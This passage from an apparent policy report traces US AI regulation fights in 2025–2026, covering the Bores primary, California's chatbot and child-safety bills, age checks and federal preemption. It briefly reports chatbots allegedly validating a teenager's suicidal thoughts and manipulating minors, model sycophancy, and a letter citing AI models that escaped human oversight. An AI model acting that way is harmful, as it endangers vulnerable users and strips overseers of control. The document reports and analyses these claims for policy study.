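In the autumn of 2025 Bores was also running for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future, a *super PAC* that favours light regulation of AI, announced that it would try to defeat him because of the RAISE Act. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not coordinate their spending with candidates. Leading the Future's donors included OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*.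 It had raised more than $100 million by June 2026.

Groups linked to Anthropic then came to Bores's defence, and outspent his opponents. AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* gives totals from federal election data:

$19.26 million for Bores + $8.15 million against him = $27.41 million.

Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, by 39.1% to 35%. It is hard to say how the AI money affected the result, because the attacks also made Bores much better known, and a separate super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting Lasher, more than Leading the Future spent attacking Bores. Lasher had also co-sponsored AI legislation, and Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) cautioned against treating the result as a simple victory for the industry.

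Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress told Fortune (2026) that the race was the only one so far in which the two sides of the AI industry had fought each other. Fortune put national spending at $22 million by "pro-innovation" groups and nearly $28 million by "pro-safety" ones. If those totals cover the same groups as the New York figures, pro-safety groups spent about two-thirds of their money on this one primary, which their candidate lost.

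OpenAI was in an awkward position in the spring of 2026. It supported a frontier bill in Illinois while its co-founder was helping to fund an effort to punish Bores, who wrote New York's. Bores's original text had a release ban, which the Illinois bill lacked, but the ban was gone from the New York law by then, and the audits in the Illinois bill made it the stricter of the two.

Bores had warned that the spending would deter other legislators, according to Newsday (2026). Illinois is a good test of that warning because its legislators voted while the advertisements were running in New York. They passed a stronger law, with no House votes against it. Support from OpenAI and Anthropic probably made that vote safer than Bores's vote had been.

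The campaign brought some of the safety camp's allies closer. The Tech Oversight Project defended Bores and called the super PAC's campaign an "unprecedented attack on AI safety legislation". There is no comparable sign of ethics groups such as AI Now or DAIR rallying to him, but this is little evidence of their views, because US tax law forbids charities to support candidates. An alliance may even have become harder, because critics had complained since 2023 that safety advocates were too close to the AI companies, and the biggest spending on behalf of a safety candidate came from groups linked to one of those companies.

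## Companion chatbot and child protection bills, 2025 to 2026

Some of the parents who campaigned for New York's RAISE Act wanted protection from chatbots, but the law covers only catastrophes. Other bills dealt with chatbots and children directly. State legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). The bills gave Encode and child-protection groups a common cause but divided the ethics camp, mainly over whether companies should check users' ages.

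### Companion chatbots and the cases behind the bills

California law defines a *companion chatbot* as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. For example, if a girl says she has quarrelled with a friend, the chatbot might ask the next day whether they have made up. Replika and Character.AI sell such chatbots. The law exempts customer-service bots, video game characters and simple voice-controlled speakers.

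It is less obvious whether ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot. The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119* (2026) contrasts companion chatbots with general-purpose models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), written two weeks later, treats ChatGPT as a possible companion because it can remember earlier chats and uses emotional language. The second reading fits the legal definition better, and without it the law would not cover one of the cases that did most to prompt these bills.

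Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His family's lawsuit alleges that over several months ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from seeking his family's help and gave him information about methods. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after forming a romantic attachment to a Character.AI chatbot. The family of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, alleges that Character.AI chatbots manipulated her emotions and encouraged her to isolate herself.

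These are allegations, and individual cases can't show how common such harm is. According to EPIC (2026), a privacy group, OpenAI has disclosed that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts. That doesn't mean ChatGPT caused those thoughts, and some users may have found the conversations helpful. The Privacy Committee's staff accepted that companion chatbots can comfort people who are lonely or under stress.

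The staff's main worry was *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with its user, which is dangerous when a teenager says he is worthless. Developers train models partly on how people rate the answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. The staff cited a Stanford study in which AI models endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did.

### SB 243 and AB 1064

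California legislators passed two bills on companion chatbots in September 2025. Senator Steve Padilla's SB 243 requires companies to maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must also tell them they are talking to AI, remind them to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images.

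AB 1064, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's LEAD for Kids Act, went further. It would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was *foreseeably capable* of encouraging self-harm, having sexually explicit conversations, giving unsupervised therapy or being excessively sycophantic.

| | SB 243 | AB 1064 |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | Duties on companies that offer chatbots | Limits on which chatbots minors may use |
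| Enforcement | Injured users can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Civil penalties and lawsuits |
| Supporters | In July 2025, pediatricians, child psychiatrists, Common Sense Media and the Transparency Coalition | In September 2025, more than two dozen groups, including Common Sense Media (sponsor), pediatricians, Tech Oversight California and Encode |
| Opponents | Trade associations, including TechNet | Trade associations, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce |
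| Result | Signed in October 2025 | Vetoed in October 2025 |

AB 1064 began as a much broader bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1064* (2025) describes an April draft modelled on the EU AI Act, under which a state board would have sorted children's AI products into four levels of risk. The draft would have banned social scoring of children, most software that detects their emotions, and scraping images of their faces without a parent's consent. European rights groups had fought for similar bans. Legislators removed these provisions from AB 1064 to cut costs and focus on chatbots.

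Newsom vetoed AB 1064 because he thought it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. His objection has some force. Suppose a chatbot encourages self-harm in only one conversation in 100,000, but has a million conversations with teenagers every day. The expected number of harmful conversations is

1,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 10 a day.

The company can foresee those ten conversations, so a strict court might have required it to exclude all minors. Supporters could reply that ten a day are too many, and that a company unable to prevent them should not sell the product to children. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blames the veto on a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign.

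Newsom had made a similar choice on frontier AI when he vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53. In both cases, he rejected the bill that could have kept a product off the market.

### Why child-safety groups left SB 243

Common Sense Media endorsed SB 243 when Padilla introduced it. At that point, the bill required regular independent audits and banned giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique that can make a product addictive. Legislators dropped the audits before the bill passed.

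Tech Oversight (2025) withdrew its support for the bill because of the 4 September amendments. It objected to weaker notifications, new exemptions for products such as video games, and minimal protection against sexual content. It also objected that the rules for minors would apply only if a company had "actual knowledge" of a user's age. A 13-year-old who enters a false date of birth may therefore get no break reminders, though the suicide protocol covers users of all ages. Tech Oversight thought the bill would give parents a false sense of security.

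California's pediatricians withdrew their support too, according to KFI AM 640's *Advocates Criticize Changes to AI Chatbot Safety Bill* (2025). Both groups supported AB 1064 at the time and may have worried that a weak law would make it easier for Newsom to veto the stronger bill. Newsom cited SB 243 in his veto message as a framework to build on the following year.

### Common Sense Media's deal with OpenAI

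In October 2025, Common Sense Media filed a ballot initiative that would have kept minors off certain chatbots, banned smartphones during the school day and let families sue for damages, according to Ballotpedia. OpenAI, which had lobbied against AB 1064, filed a competing measure that largely repeated existing law, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI, children's advocates join forces on initiative to protect kids from chatbots* (2026).

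On 9 January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It required companies to estimate users' ages, apply protective settings for minors and undergo independent audits. But it dropped the right to sue and relied on the attorney general for enforcement, as Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) explains. James Steyer, Common Sense Media's chief executive, said he would use whatever strategy got child-safety rules adopted.

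His former allies were unhappy, partly because he had negotiated with OpenAI without them. In LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California criticised the measure for covering only "severe harms", which they feared would exclude emotional distress. Amending it would also have taken a two-thirds vote of the legislature, which is a serious problem for a law on chatbots because legislators might need to respond quickly to new products.

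In March, EPIC and a coalition of child-safety and technology groups asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure. They argued that a company facing lawsuits over teenagers' suicides should not write the rules. OpenAI and Common Sense Media put it on hold, and legislators took over much of its framework.

### SB 1119 and AB 2023

Legislators first put that framework into two parallel bills, SB 1119 by Padilla and AB 2023 by Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks. The Assembly passed AB 2023 in May 2026. The three legislators then worked together on SB 1119, which they named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. According to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, SB 1119 passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, and went to Newsom.

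The bill as passed would require companies to assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, submit to independent audits and send the findings to the attorney general. A child's default settings would include time limits, no notifications and limits on what the chatbot retains from earlier conversations, and only a parent could change them. Families could sue over violations of the rules on crisis referrals, parental notice, default settings and harmful output.

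SB 1119 brings back much of AB 1064 with a different legal test. A company would be liable if it failed to take reasonable measures to prevent harmful output, such as encouraging self-harm or romantic roleplay. A chatbot that produced such output once in 100,000 conversations could therefore stay on the market if its developer had taken those measures. The new test addresses Newsom's objection more directly than SB 243 did, and the bill restores the right to sue that Common Sense Media had given up in its deal with OpenAI.

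In July 2026, committee registers listed ten supporters of the bill: Encode, Common Sense Media, Children Now, Mothers Against Media Addiction, CITED, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, the Transparency Coalition, Project Liberty, the Los Angeles school district and Alameda County's education office. Some other groups wanted a stronger bill. In June, a teachers' union registered "support if amended" because it wanted an explicit ban on chatbots that simulate friendship or affection with children. The Children's Advocacy Institute and Parent Collective wanted provisions from New York's S 9051, which prohibits companion chatbots for minors and carries fines of up to $25,000 per violation. New York's legislature passed that bill in June, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026).

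The industry's opposition was mostly conditional. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies complained that "excessively sycophantic" was too subjective a standard and that children vary too much for companies to predict severe emotional harm. TechNet objected to daily time limits that would also apply to a 17-year-old using a general assistant for schoolwork. Large penalties made these uncertainties more worrying. Under the July text, a negligent violation could cost up to $5,000 per child, so one affecting 10,000 children could cost

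10,000 × $5,000 = $50 million.

The maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53 is $1 million.

### What the safety groups wanted

Encode is the only organisation with roots in the safety camp on either SB 1119 register. FLI, the Secure AI Project and the CAIS Action Fund are on neither. FLI has signed a letter to Congress alongside children's and parents' groups, but that is weaker evidence of an alliance than a position on a specific chatbot bill. Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction had both backed the safety groups' bill, SB 53, which is more support than most safety groups gave the child-protection groups' bill, SB 1119.

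Encode publicly argued for AB 1064 by pointing to harm that had already happened. In Common Sense Media's *Kids’ Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064* (2025), Encode's Adam Billen named Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer and warned that AI "could become far more dangerous for children than social media ever was". He wanted California's leaders to keep their promise not to repeat their mistakes with social media.

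The bills would also help a group that wanted to make developers responsible for their models. SB 1119 would require risk assessments before release, independent audits and incident reports, all of which safety groups had sought for frontier models. Chatbot laws could ease the shortage of AI auditors that staff had noted when SB 53 still required audits. The subject was also popular with legislators, as the 64 to 4 vote shows, whereas SB 1047 had passed the Assembly by 49 to 15.

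Encode's statements suggest that it treated child protection both as an end in itself and as a route to wider rules. It called for immediate action after Setzer's death and campaigned against sexual deepfakes in schools, in keeping with its origins as an ethics campaign. It also urged legislators to strengthen SB 1119, which was already likely to pass. A group that only wanted a precedent for regulating AI would have had little reason to do that.

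Encode also used children's safety to defend other laws. In 2025 it joined Fairplay, Common Sense Media and Young People's Alliance in leading a letter against a federal moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The signatories mentioned children alongside scams against the elderly and deepfakes of artists. A moratorium would also have threatened laws on frontier models, so the letter served Encode's wider agenda, whether or not that was its main purpose.

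Whistleblower advocates used Adam Raine's death to argue for state whistleblower laws. In a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), they wrote that OpenAI's systems had reportedly detected warning signs in his conversations, but that no employee would have had legal protection for reporting them outside the company. SB 53 would not have protected such an employee, because it covers only reports about catastrophic risks or violations of SB 53 itself, which do not include the death of one teenager.

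### Age checks and free speech

Any rule that applies only to children requires a company to know which of its users are children. Child-protection groups want companies to determine users' ages, but civil-liberties groups such as EFF object to the methods they might use.

The dispute is sharpest over the federal GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify every user's age with something stronger than a typed date of birth, such as a government ID. Companies could also face criminal fines over chatbots that draw minors into sexual conversations or encourage suicide.

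EFF argues that age checks mean collecting sensitive information from every user, including adults. Hackers could steal the ID documents or face scans, and people without an ID could lose access. Someone may not ask about an abusive partner or a medical condition if the company knows who she is. EFF also thinks teenagers have a right to information, and that broad definitions could cut them off from useful general-purpose tools as well as companion chatbots.

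Supporters of age checks reply that without them companies can ignore the fact that some users are children. Tech Oversight made this point about SB 243's "actual knowledge" rule, and the Judiciary Committee's staff added that parents can't supervise every device. A ban on harmful conversations with minors does little for children whom the company treats as adults.

California tried to compromise in AB 1043, which Newsom signed on the same day as SB 243. From 2027, a parent setting up a phone or computer will be able to enter a child's age. The device will then send each app only the user's age range: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. The app's developer can't then claim not to know the user's age range. SB 1119 would require chatbot companies to use this information.

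This avoids most of the ID problem, but it depends on parents setting up the device correctly, and a child who borrows an adult's laptop will still look like an adult. Oakland Privacy suggested applying SB 1119 to all users, and the April 2026 text would have let companies do so instead of checking ages. No one would have had to prove their age, but adults would have faced the same time limits and content restrictions as children. The dispute is hard to resolve because a company must either learn something about its users' ages or treat everyone alike.

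The Privacy Committee's staff thought the First Amendment gives AI output little protection when no person has chosen the words. They pointed out that the judge in the Setzer case had rejected Character.AI's free-speech defence. They also argued that, for most of the output SB 1119 would restrict, an adult who said the same thing to a child could get into legal trouble.

That argument is persuasive for sexual messages to a 12-year-old but less so for flattery, which is rarely illegal. The staff themselves quoted the law professor Cass Sunstein's warning that restricting AI's speech might violate people's rights. A company worried about penalties might also block every conversation about suicide, including one with a girl asking how to help a friend. The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, warned that the sycophancy rule would invite censorship.

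In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta won an injunction against a 2022 California law on children's online services. The courts objected that requirements such as estimating users' ages and assessing risks to children restricted speech. AB 1043's signal may be easier to defend because companies don't have to estimate users' ages, but SB 1119's risk assessments could face a similar challenge.

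Ethics groups don't form clear sides on these bills. The Center for AI and Digital Policy supported SB 1119, and EPIC has published its own model chatbot law, but EFF is not listed in either SB 1119 register. Ambrose, writing for a technology think tank, opposes age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans, and prefers transparency and parental controls. As with use-based rules, some civil-liberties objections suit the industry, but EFF's concern for anonymous users is not commercial.

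The GUARD Act soon faced competing bills in Congress. In June 2026, Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act, which emphasizes privacy and parental control, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). In July, Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted proposed parental safeguards and a ban on romantic conversations between chatbots and children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

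The House passed a wider package on children's online safety on 29 June, as PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports. In August a Senate committee advanced four proposals, some on chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Several senators called the House package "toothless", and the two chambers still had to agree on a common text.

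## Federal attempts to override state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

While some members of Congress were writing new rules on chatbots, others wanted a federal law that would override, or *preempt*, state AI laws. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can forbid states from regulating a subject even if it doesn't replace their laws.

A federal law can set a *floor*, which states may exceed, or a *ceiling*, which they may not. New York's RAISE Act, for example, will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. If Congress set a 15-day limit as a floor, New York could keep its stricter deadline, but if the limit were a ceiling, developers could take 15 days everywhere.

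### The moratorium and the defence bill

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The bill exempted laws that apply to everyone. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that it would have replaced the rest with "essentially nothing".

Both ethics and safety groups stood to lose from the moratorium. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025), a policy group, found that it would block laws on frontier models, such as the RAISE Act, and could also have sweeping effects on rules for algorithms in general.

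Opponents sent Congress several letters. Demand Progress, which campaigns against corporate power, organised one. Truthout's *Dangerous Giveaway to Big Tech CEOs Included in GOP’s Draft Budget Bill* gives a partial list of the signatories, which includes the American Federation of Teachers, the Service Employees International Union, Public Citizen and the Center for Democracy & Technology, but no safety group. Encode and three children's and youth groups led another letter. A third came from 260 state legislators, 130 of them Republicans, according to Public Citizen's *Congress Should Heed State Lawmakers’ Request to Oppose AI Preemption*.

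The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium. Public Citizen credited an alliance of Democrats, Republicans, social conservatives, parents' groups, medical professionals and child-protection groups. It did not mention AI ethics or safety groups. Republicans controlled the Senate, so the most important opponents were probably conservatives who cared about children or states' rights, regardless of their views on AI research.

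Despite the lopsided vote against preemption, its supporters tried within months to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential and rarely rejects. The text released on 7 December left it out. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that ARI credited the omission to state legislators, parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers. Senate majority leader John Thune said "both sides are kind of dug in".

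### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump signed an executive order on the subject four days later. A president can't repeal state laws, so the order relied on lawsuits and federal funding. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome", and the Commerce Department to list problematic laws. It also threatened to withhold broadband grants and other funds, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

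The White House said it would not target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, which gave child-protection groups some reassurance. The administration made its intentions for other state laws clear on 20 March 2026, when it asked Congress to stop states from enforcing restrictions that address safety and discrimination. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) describes the reaction in the states.

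Civil-liberties groups, consumer groups and politicians from both parties criticised the order. It had little visible effect, and by mid-June the White House had not indicated that it had sued a state or withheld money under it. State legislators had by then introduced more AI bills than in the previous year.

### What the Great American AI Act would have overridden

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium. This time he and Trahan offered federal rules in return for preemption, which made the draft a better test than the moratorium of what each camp wanted.

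The draft would have required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and hire federally licensed auditors every six months. The auditors would have judged both whether a developer's framework was adequate and whether the company followed it. The Illinois law, the strictest state law on this point, requires auditors to judge only whether the company followed its framework. Developers could have been fined up to $1 million a day. But the first audit would not have been due until a year after the law took effect, and the audit section would have expired after three years, so the draft provided for only about two years of audits.

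The preemption clause in *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". *Development* meant what a developer does before making a model available, including training, testing and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still have regulated how companies deploy and use AI, and their general laws on matters such as civil rights would have remained in force.

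In *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), Congresswoman Lori Trahan's staff explained which laws they thought this clause covered. Bullock, who researches catastrophic risk at the Institute for Law & AI, thought it covered more laws than that.

| State laws | Trahan's office | Bullock |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois | Replaced by similar federal duties | Overridden |
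| California's AB 2013, on summaries of training data | Overridden | Overridden |
| California's SB 942, on watermarks | Partly overridden; voluntary standards instead | Not discussed |
| Colorado's law on automated decisions | Not named; rules on use survive | "Almost certainly" overridden |
| Texas's ban on developing AI to make child sexual abuse material | Not named; general laws on such material survive | "Almost certainly" overridden |
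| Chatbot laws such as Idaho's | Not named; rules on use survive | Uncertain |

By the sponsors' account, their proposal would have replaced the safety groups' laws and weakened or eliminated the two Californian transparency laws. Gebru and her co-authors had wanted both kinds of transparency in 2023, so the ethics camp had more at stake than the division between development and use suggests.

Under the draft, anyone who fine-tunes a model is a developer, including a small company that adapts a language model to score job applications. Testing the model before release counts as part of development. The draft would therefore have put at risk a state law that, like California's proposed AB 2930, made the company check its software for bias before selling it. A law that made the employer explain a rejection would have been much safer.

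Bullock's wider reading depends on the word "specifically". No existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody knows how courts would interpret it. They might consider only a state law's stated subject, or they might consider its effect. Bullock expected them to consider its effect, citing a case in which California had banned the sale of meat from certain pigs. The Supreme Court held that the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same logic, a ban on selling a chatbot that encourages self-harm could in effect regulate how developers train it.

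This is a reasonable worry about chatbots, but Bullock was probably too confident about Colorado. Most of the Colorado law's requirements, such as notice, an explanation and human review, apply after an employer or a bank has started using the software. The draft explicitly protected state laws on such use.

### Objections from groups whose laws were spared

Groups working on children, jobs and discrimination objected anyway. In Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), dated 18 June, more than 130 signatories, mostly organisations, asked Congress to reject the draft. They included AI Now, Access Now, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, the research institute Data & Society, Common Sense Media, ParentsTogether Action and several unions. The Alliance for Secure AI was the only well-known safety group to sign.

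The signatories called the draft's plans for audits and enforcement by state attorneys general legitimate, but said Congress could pass them without preempting state laws. They also pointed out that the draft would not require any company to keep a dangerous product off the market.

Their main argument was that development and use can't be separated. They wrote that the only way to stop a model from explaining how to build a bioweapon is to train it not to. The companies' safety frameworks treat filters on a finished model as a last line of defence. Almost any rule on how an AI must behave could therefore become a rule on development. Critics of AB 1064, California's vetoed chatbot bill, had already complained that it would force companies to change how they trained their models.

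The signatories overstated this in places. One of their examples was an algorithm that denies loans because of race, but a state could punish the lender under its general civil-rights law, which the draft would have left in place. Their argument about cost was stronger. An attorney general with a small budget might drop a good case if it required years of litigation over the meaning of "development." "Preemption does not have to win in court to win," they wrote. That objection holds even if the courts would eventually have sided with the sponsors.

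The Writers Guild of America West, the Songwriters Guild of America and the Society of Composers & Lyricists also signed. They had a more direct interest, because AB 2013 helps writers and musicians find out whether a company has trained a model on their work.

Civil-rights groups objected to what the draft left out. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights said in Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) that "leaving civil rights behind is unacceptable". The draft offered nothing new against discrimination in hiring or housing, so these groups would have had to accept limits on the states in exchange for protection from other risks. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) also criticized the draft, according to 860 AM The Answer's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception*.

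Safety groups also opposed the draft, although it offered them more than any earlier federal bill. ARI's president, Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). ARI paid for advertisements against the draft in Trahan's home state and published a protest letter from more than 200 legislators in 42 states. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". He said states already did more on child safety and consumer protection, so a safety group was defending its allies' priorities as well as its own.

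### Whether to trade state laws for a federal one

Steinhauser's test leaves room for a deal if the federal protections are strong enough. Bullock said an "overwhelming majority" of the safety community would probably have supported the draft or stayed neutral if it had overridden only the three states' frontier laws and replaced them with stronger federal ones. This was an informed guess, but it is the plainest statement from the safety side that some preemption would be acceptable.

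Bullock had three main reasons for wanting a federal law:

- States lack the staff. Illinois leaves companies to choose and pay their auditors, who may compete to be lenient. The Commerce Department could license auditors and write detailed rules for them.
- Companies can satisfy the state laws with very little. According to Bullock, xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only in general terms.
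- Without a law, the White House improvises. On 12 June it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public.

Companies would also have hired their own auditors under the federal draft, which weakens the first reason. Licensing would have helped only if the department was willing to revoke licences, and Bullock conceded that the Commerce Secretary had generally been sceptical about AI safety.

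Even so, Bullock thought the June draft would do more harm than good. Its worst effect would have been on laws that states had not yet passed, because risks were likely to grow over the following three years and states had found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws.

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, the bill would preempt state laws only on audits, incident reports, and transparency about catastrophic risk. It expressly protects state laws on minors and on the use of AI. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power none of the three states' laws grants.

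Several of the draft's critics welcomed the new version. In *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Encode's Nathan Calvin called it a step in the right direction but said that important issues remained. Trahan's staff chose favourable quotations. Public Knowledge's change of position is more telling. The consumer advocacy group had opposed the June draft because it considered the preemption too broad, but it backed the July bill, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, also from Trahan's office.

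ARI was less satisfied. In its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson objected that preemption would start immediately, while the federal auditing system would take years to build. The bill gives the Commerce Department 180 days just to write the main rules. During the gap, developers might have had neither state nor federal auditors. He also pointed out that the June draft's three-year limit on preemption was gone, so the states would lose their powers permanently.

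The June draft had threatened some of what every group wanted, which helped produce a very broad coalition against it. Under the July bill's narrower clause, the groups behind chatbot and discrimination laws could expect to keep them, but the safety groups had to decide whether a federal law was worth losing the state laws they had spent two years winning.

### The letter of 16 September 2026

In early September, Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing a separate Senate bill. The draft would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, although companies could challenge the decision in court. Stan (2026), relaying a Reuters report in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, writes that the draft would also override state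 AI laws. The senators had not published the text, so people outside the talks could not tell which laws it would override.

Twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate on 16 September, in a letter published by ARI (2026). They wanted the government, rather than companies, to set binding safety standards for advanced AI and require independent evaluations. They also asked Congress to set minimum requirements and let states add to them.

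The signatories said that the most advanced systems posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". The Future of Life Institute (FLI) and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund had used such language for years. Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen, which were not known for such warnings, also signed, as did the Institute for Family Studies, which works on marriage and family policy.

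| | 18 June letter | 16 September letter |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | More than 130 | 20 organisations, 5 individuals |
| Safety groups | Alliance for Secure AI | Alliance for Secure AI, ARI, CAIS Action Fund, FAR.AI, FLI, Secure AI Project |
| Ethics groups | AI Now, Access Now, Data & Society, Center for AI and Digital Policy and others | Tech Oversight Project comes closest |
| Harms named | Harm to children, sexual deepfakes, bias, cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Catastrophe, loss of control, cybercrime by AI models |
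| On preemption | Reject the draft | Set a floor; keep states' right to go further |

Eight organisations signed both letters: the Alliance for Secure AI, Common Cause, Common Sense Media, Demand Progress Action, Design It For Us, Economic Security Project Action, Public Citizen and the Tech Oversight Project. The seven other than the Alliance for Secure AI are mostly public-interest allies and provided most of the connection between the two coalitions.

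The allies' signatures are stronger evidence of agreement than their support for SB 1047 was, because this time consumer and democracy groups endorsed the safety camp's reasons instead of giving their own. Incidents that summer had helped bring the groups together. The letter cites cases in which AI models escaped human oversight and committed what the signatories called cybersecurity crimes. The central demand was also familiar to consumer groups, who have long argued that companies shouldn't write their own safety rules.

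AI Now, DAIR, EFF, EPIC and the ACLU did not sign the September letter. AI Now had signed the June letter, so it was evidently willing to oppose preemption jointly, and its charitable status had not stopped it. The June letter mentioned biological weapons alongside bias and deepfakes. The September letter does not mention bias, privacy or work, and it mentions chatbots and children only as one of several other matters that "deserve Congress's attention". That may have put AI Now off, or ARI may not have asked it to sign. The ACLU had criticised the June draft separately. DAIR, EFF and EPIC signed neither letter, so their views of the September text are unknown.

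The request about state laws was slightly ambiguous. A federal floor would let states add any rules they liked, which the FRONTIER Act would not. But the signatories also warned against replacing strong state laws with "weaker federal standards", which could imply that stronger ones would be acceptable. This wording let Public Knowledge and Encode, which had already praised the FRONTIER Act with its ceiling on state rules, sign alongside groups that opposed replacing state laws with any federal standard.

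### Where the federal bills stood in December 2026

The Senate talks were already in trouble when the letter arrived. A week earlier, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had publicly raised her concerns (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). By the end of the month the talks had stalled. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement and that a committee vote would have to wait for the lame duck session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress. He said he was "frustrated by that" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

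As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed any of these proposals, and California's SB 53 remains in force. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July and is still pending there, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two days after the New York and Illinois laws take effect.

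## What explains when the groups aligned and when they split

In June 2026 AI Now signed a letter against federal preemption alongside a safety group, but three months later it did not sign the safety groups' own letter to the Senate. The table covers ten fights in which each camp had to decide whether to take part. It omits the dispute over Open Philanthropy's fellows in Washington, which involved no bill or policy text.

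| Case | Kind of rule | Harms named | Who led | Who joined | Who was absent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules on general-purpose AI | Model-based | Open-ended, with bias, self-harm and data leaks as examples | Both camps | Both camps | Neither camp | The EU adopted them, with extra duties for the largest models |
| EU bans on surveillance and predictive policing | Use-based | Mass surveillance, discrimination | Ethics groups | Migrants', disability and consumer groups | Safety groups | The EU adopted bans with exceptions for police |
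| EU code of practice | Model-based | Four large-scale risks first, discrimination and privacy below them | Independent chairs | Rights groups and two safety-minded groups protested against the ranking | FLI, EDRi and Access Now did not sign the protest | The chairs partly gave way |
| SB 1047 | Model-based | Catastrophe | CAIS Action Fund, Encode, Economic Security California Action | Unions, actors, women's groups | AI Now, DAIR; EFF wanted most of the bill removed | Newsom vetoed it |
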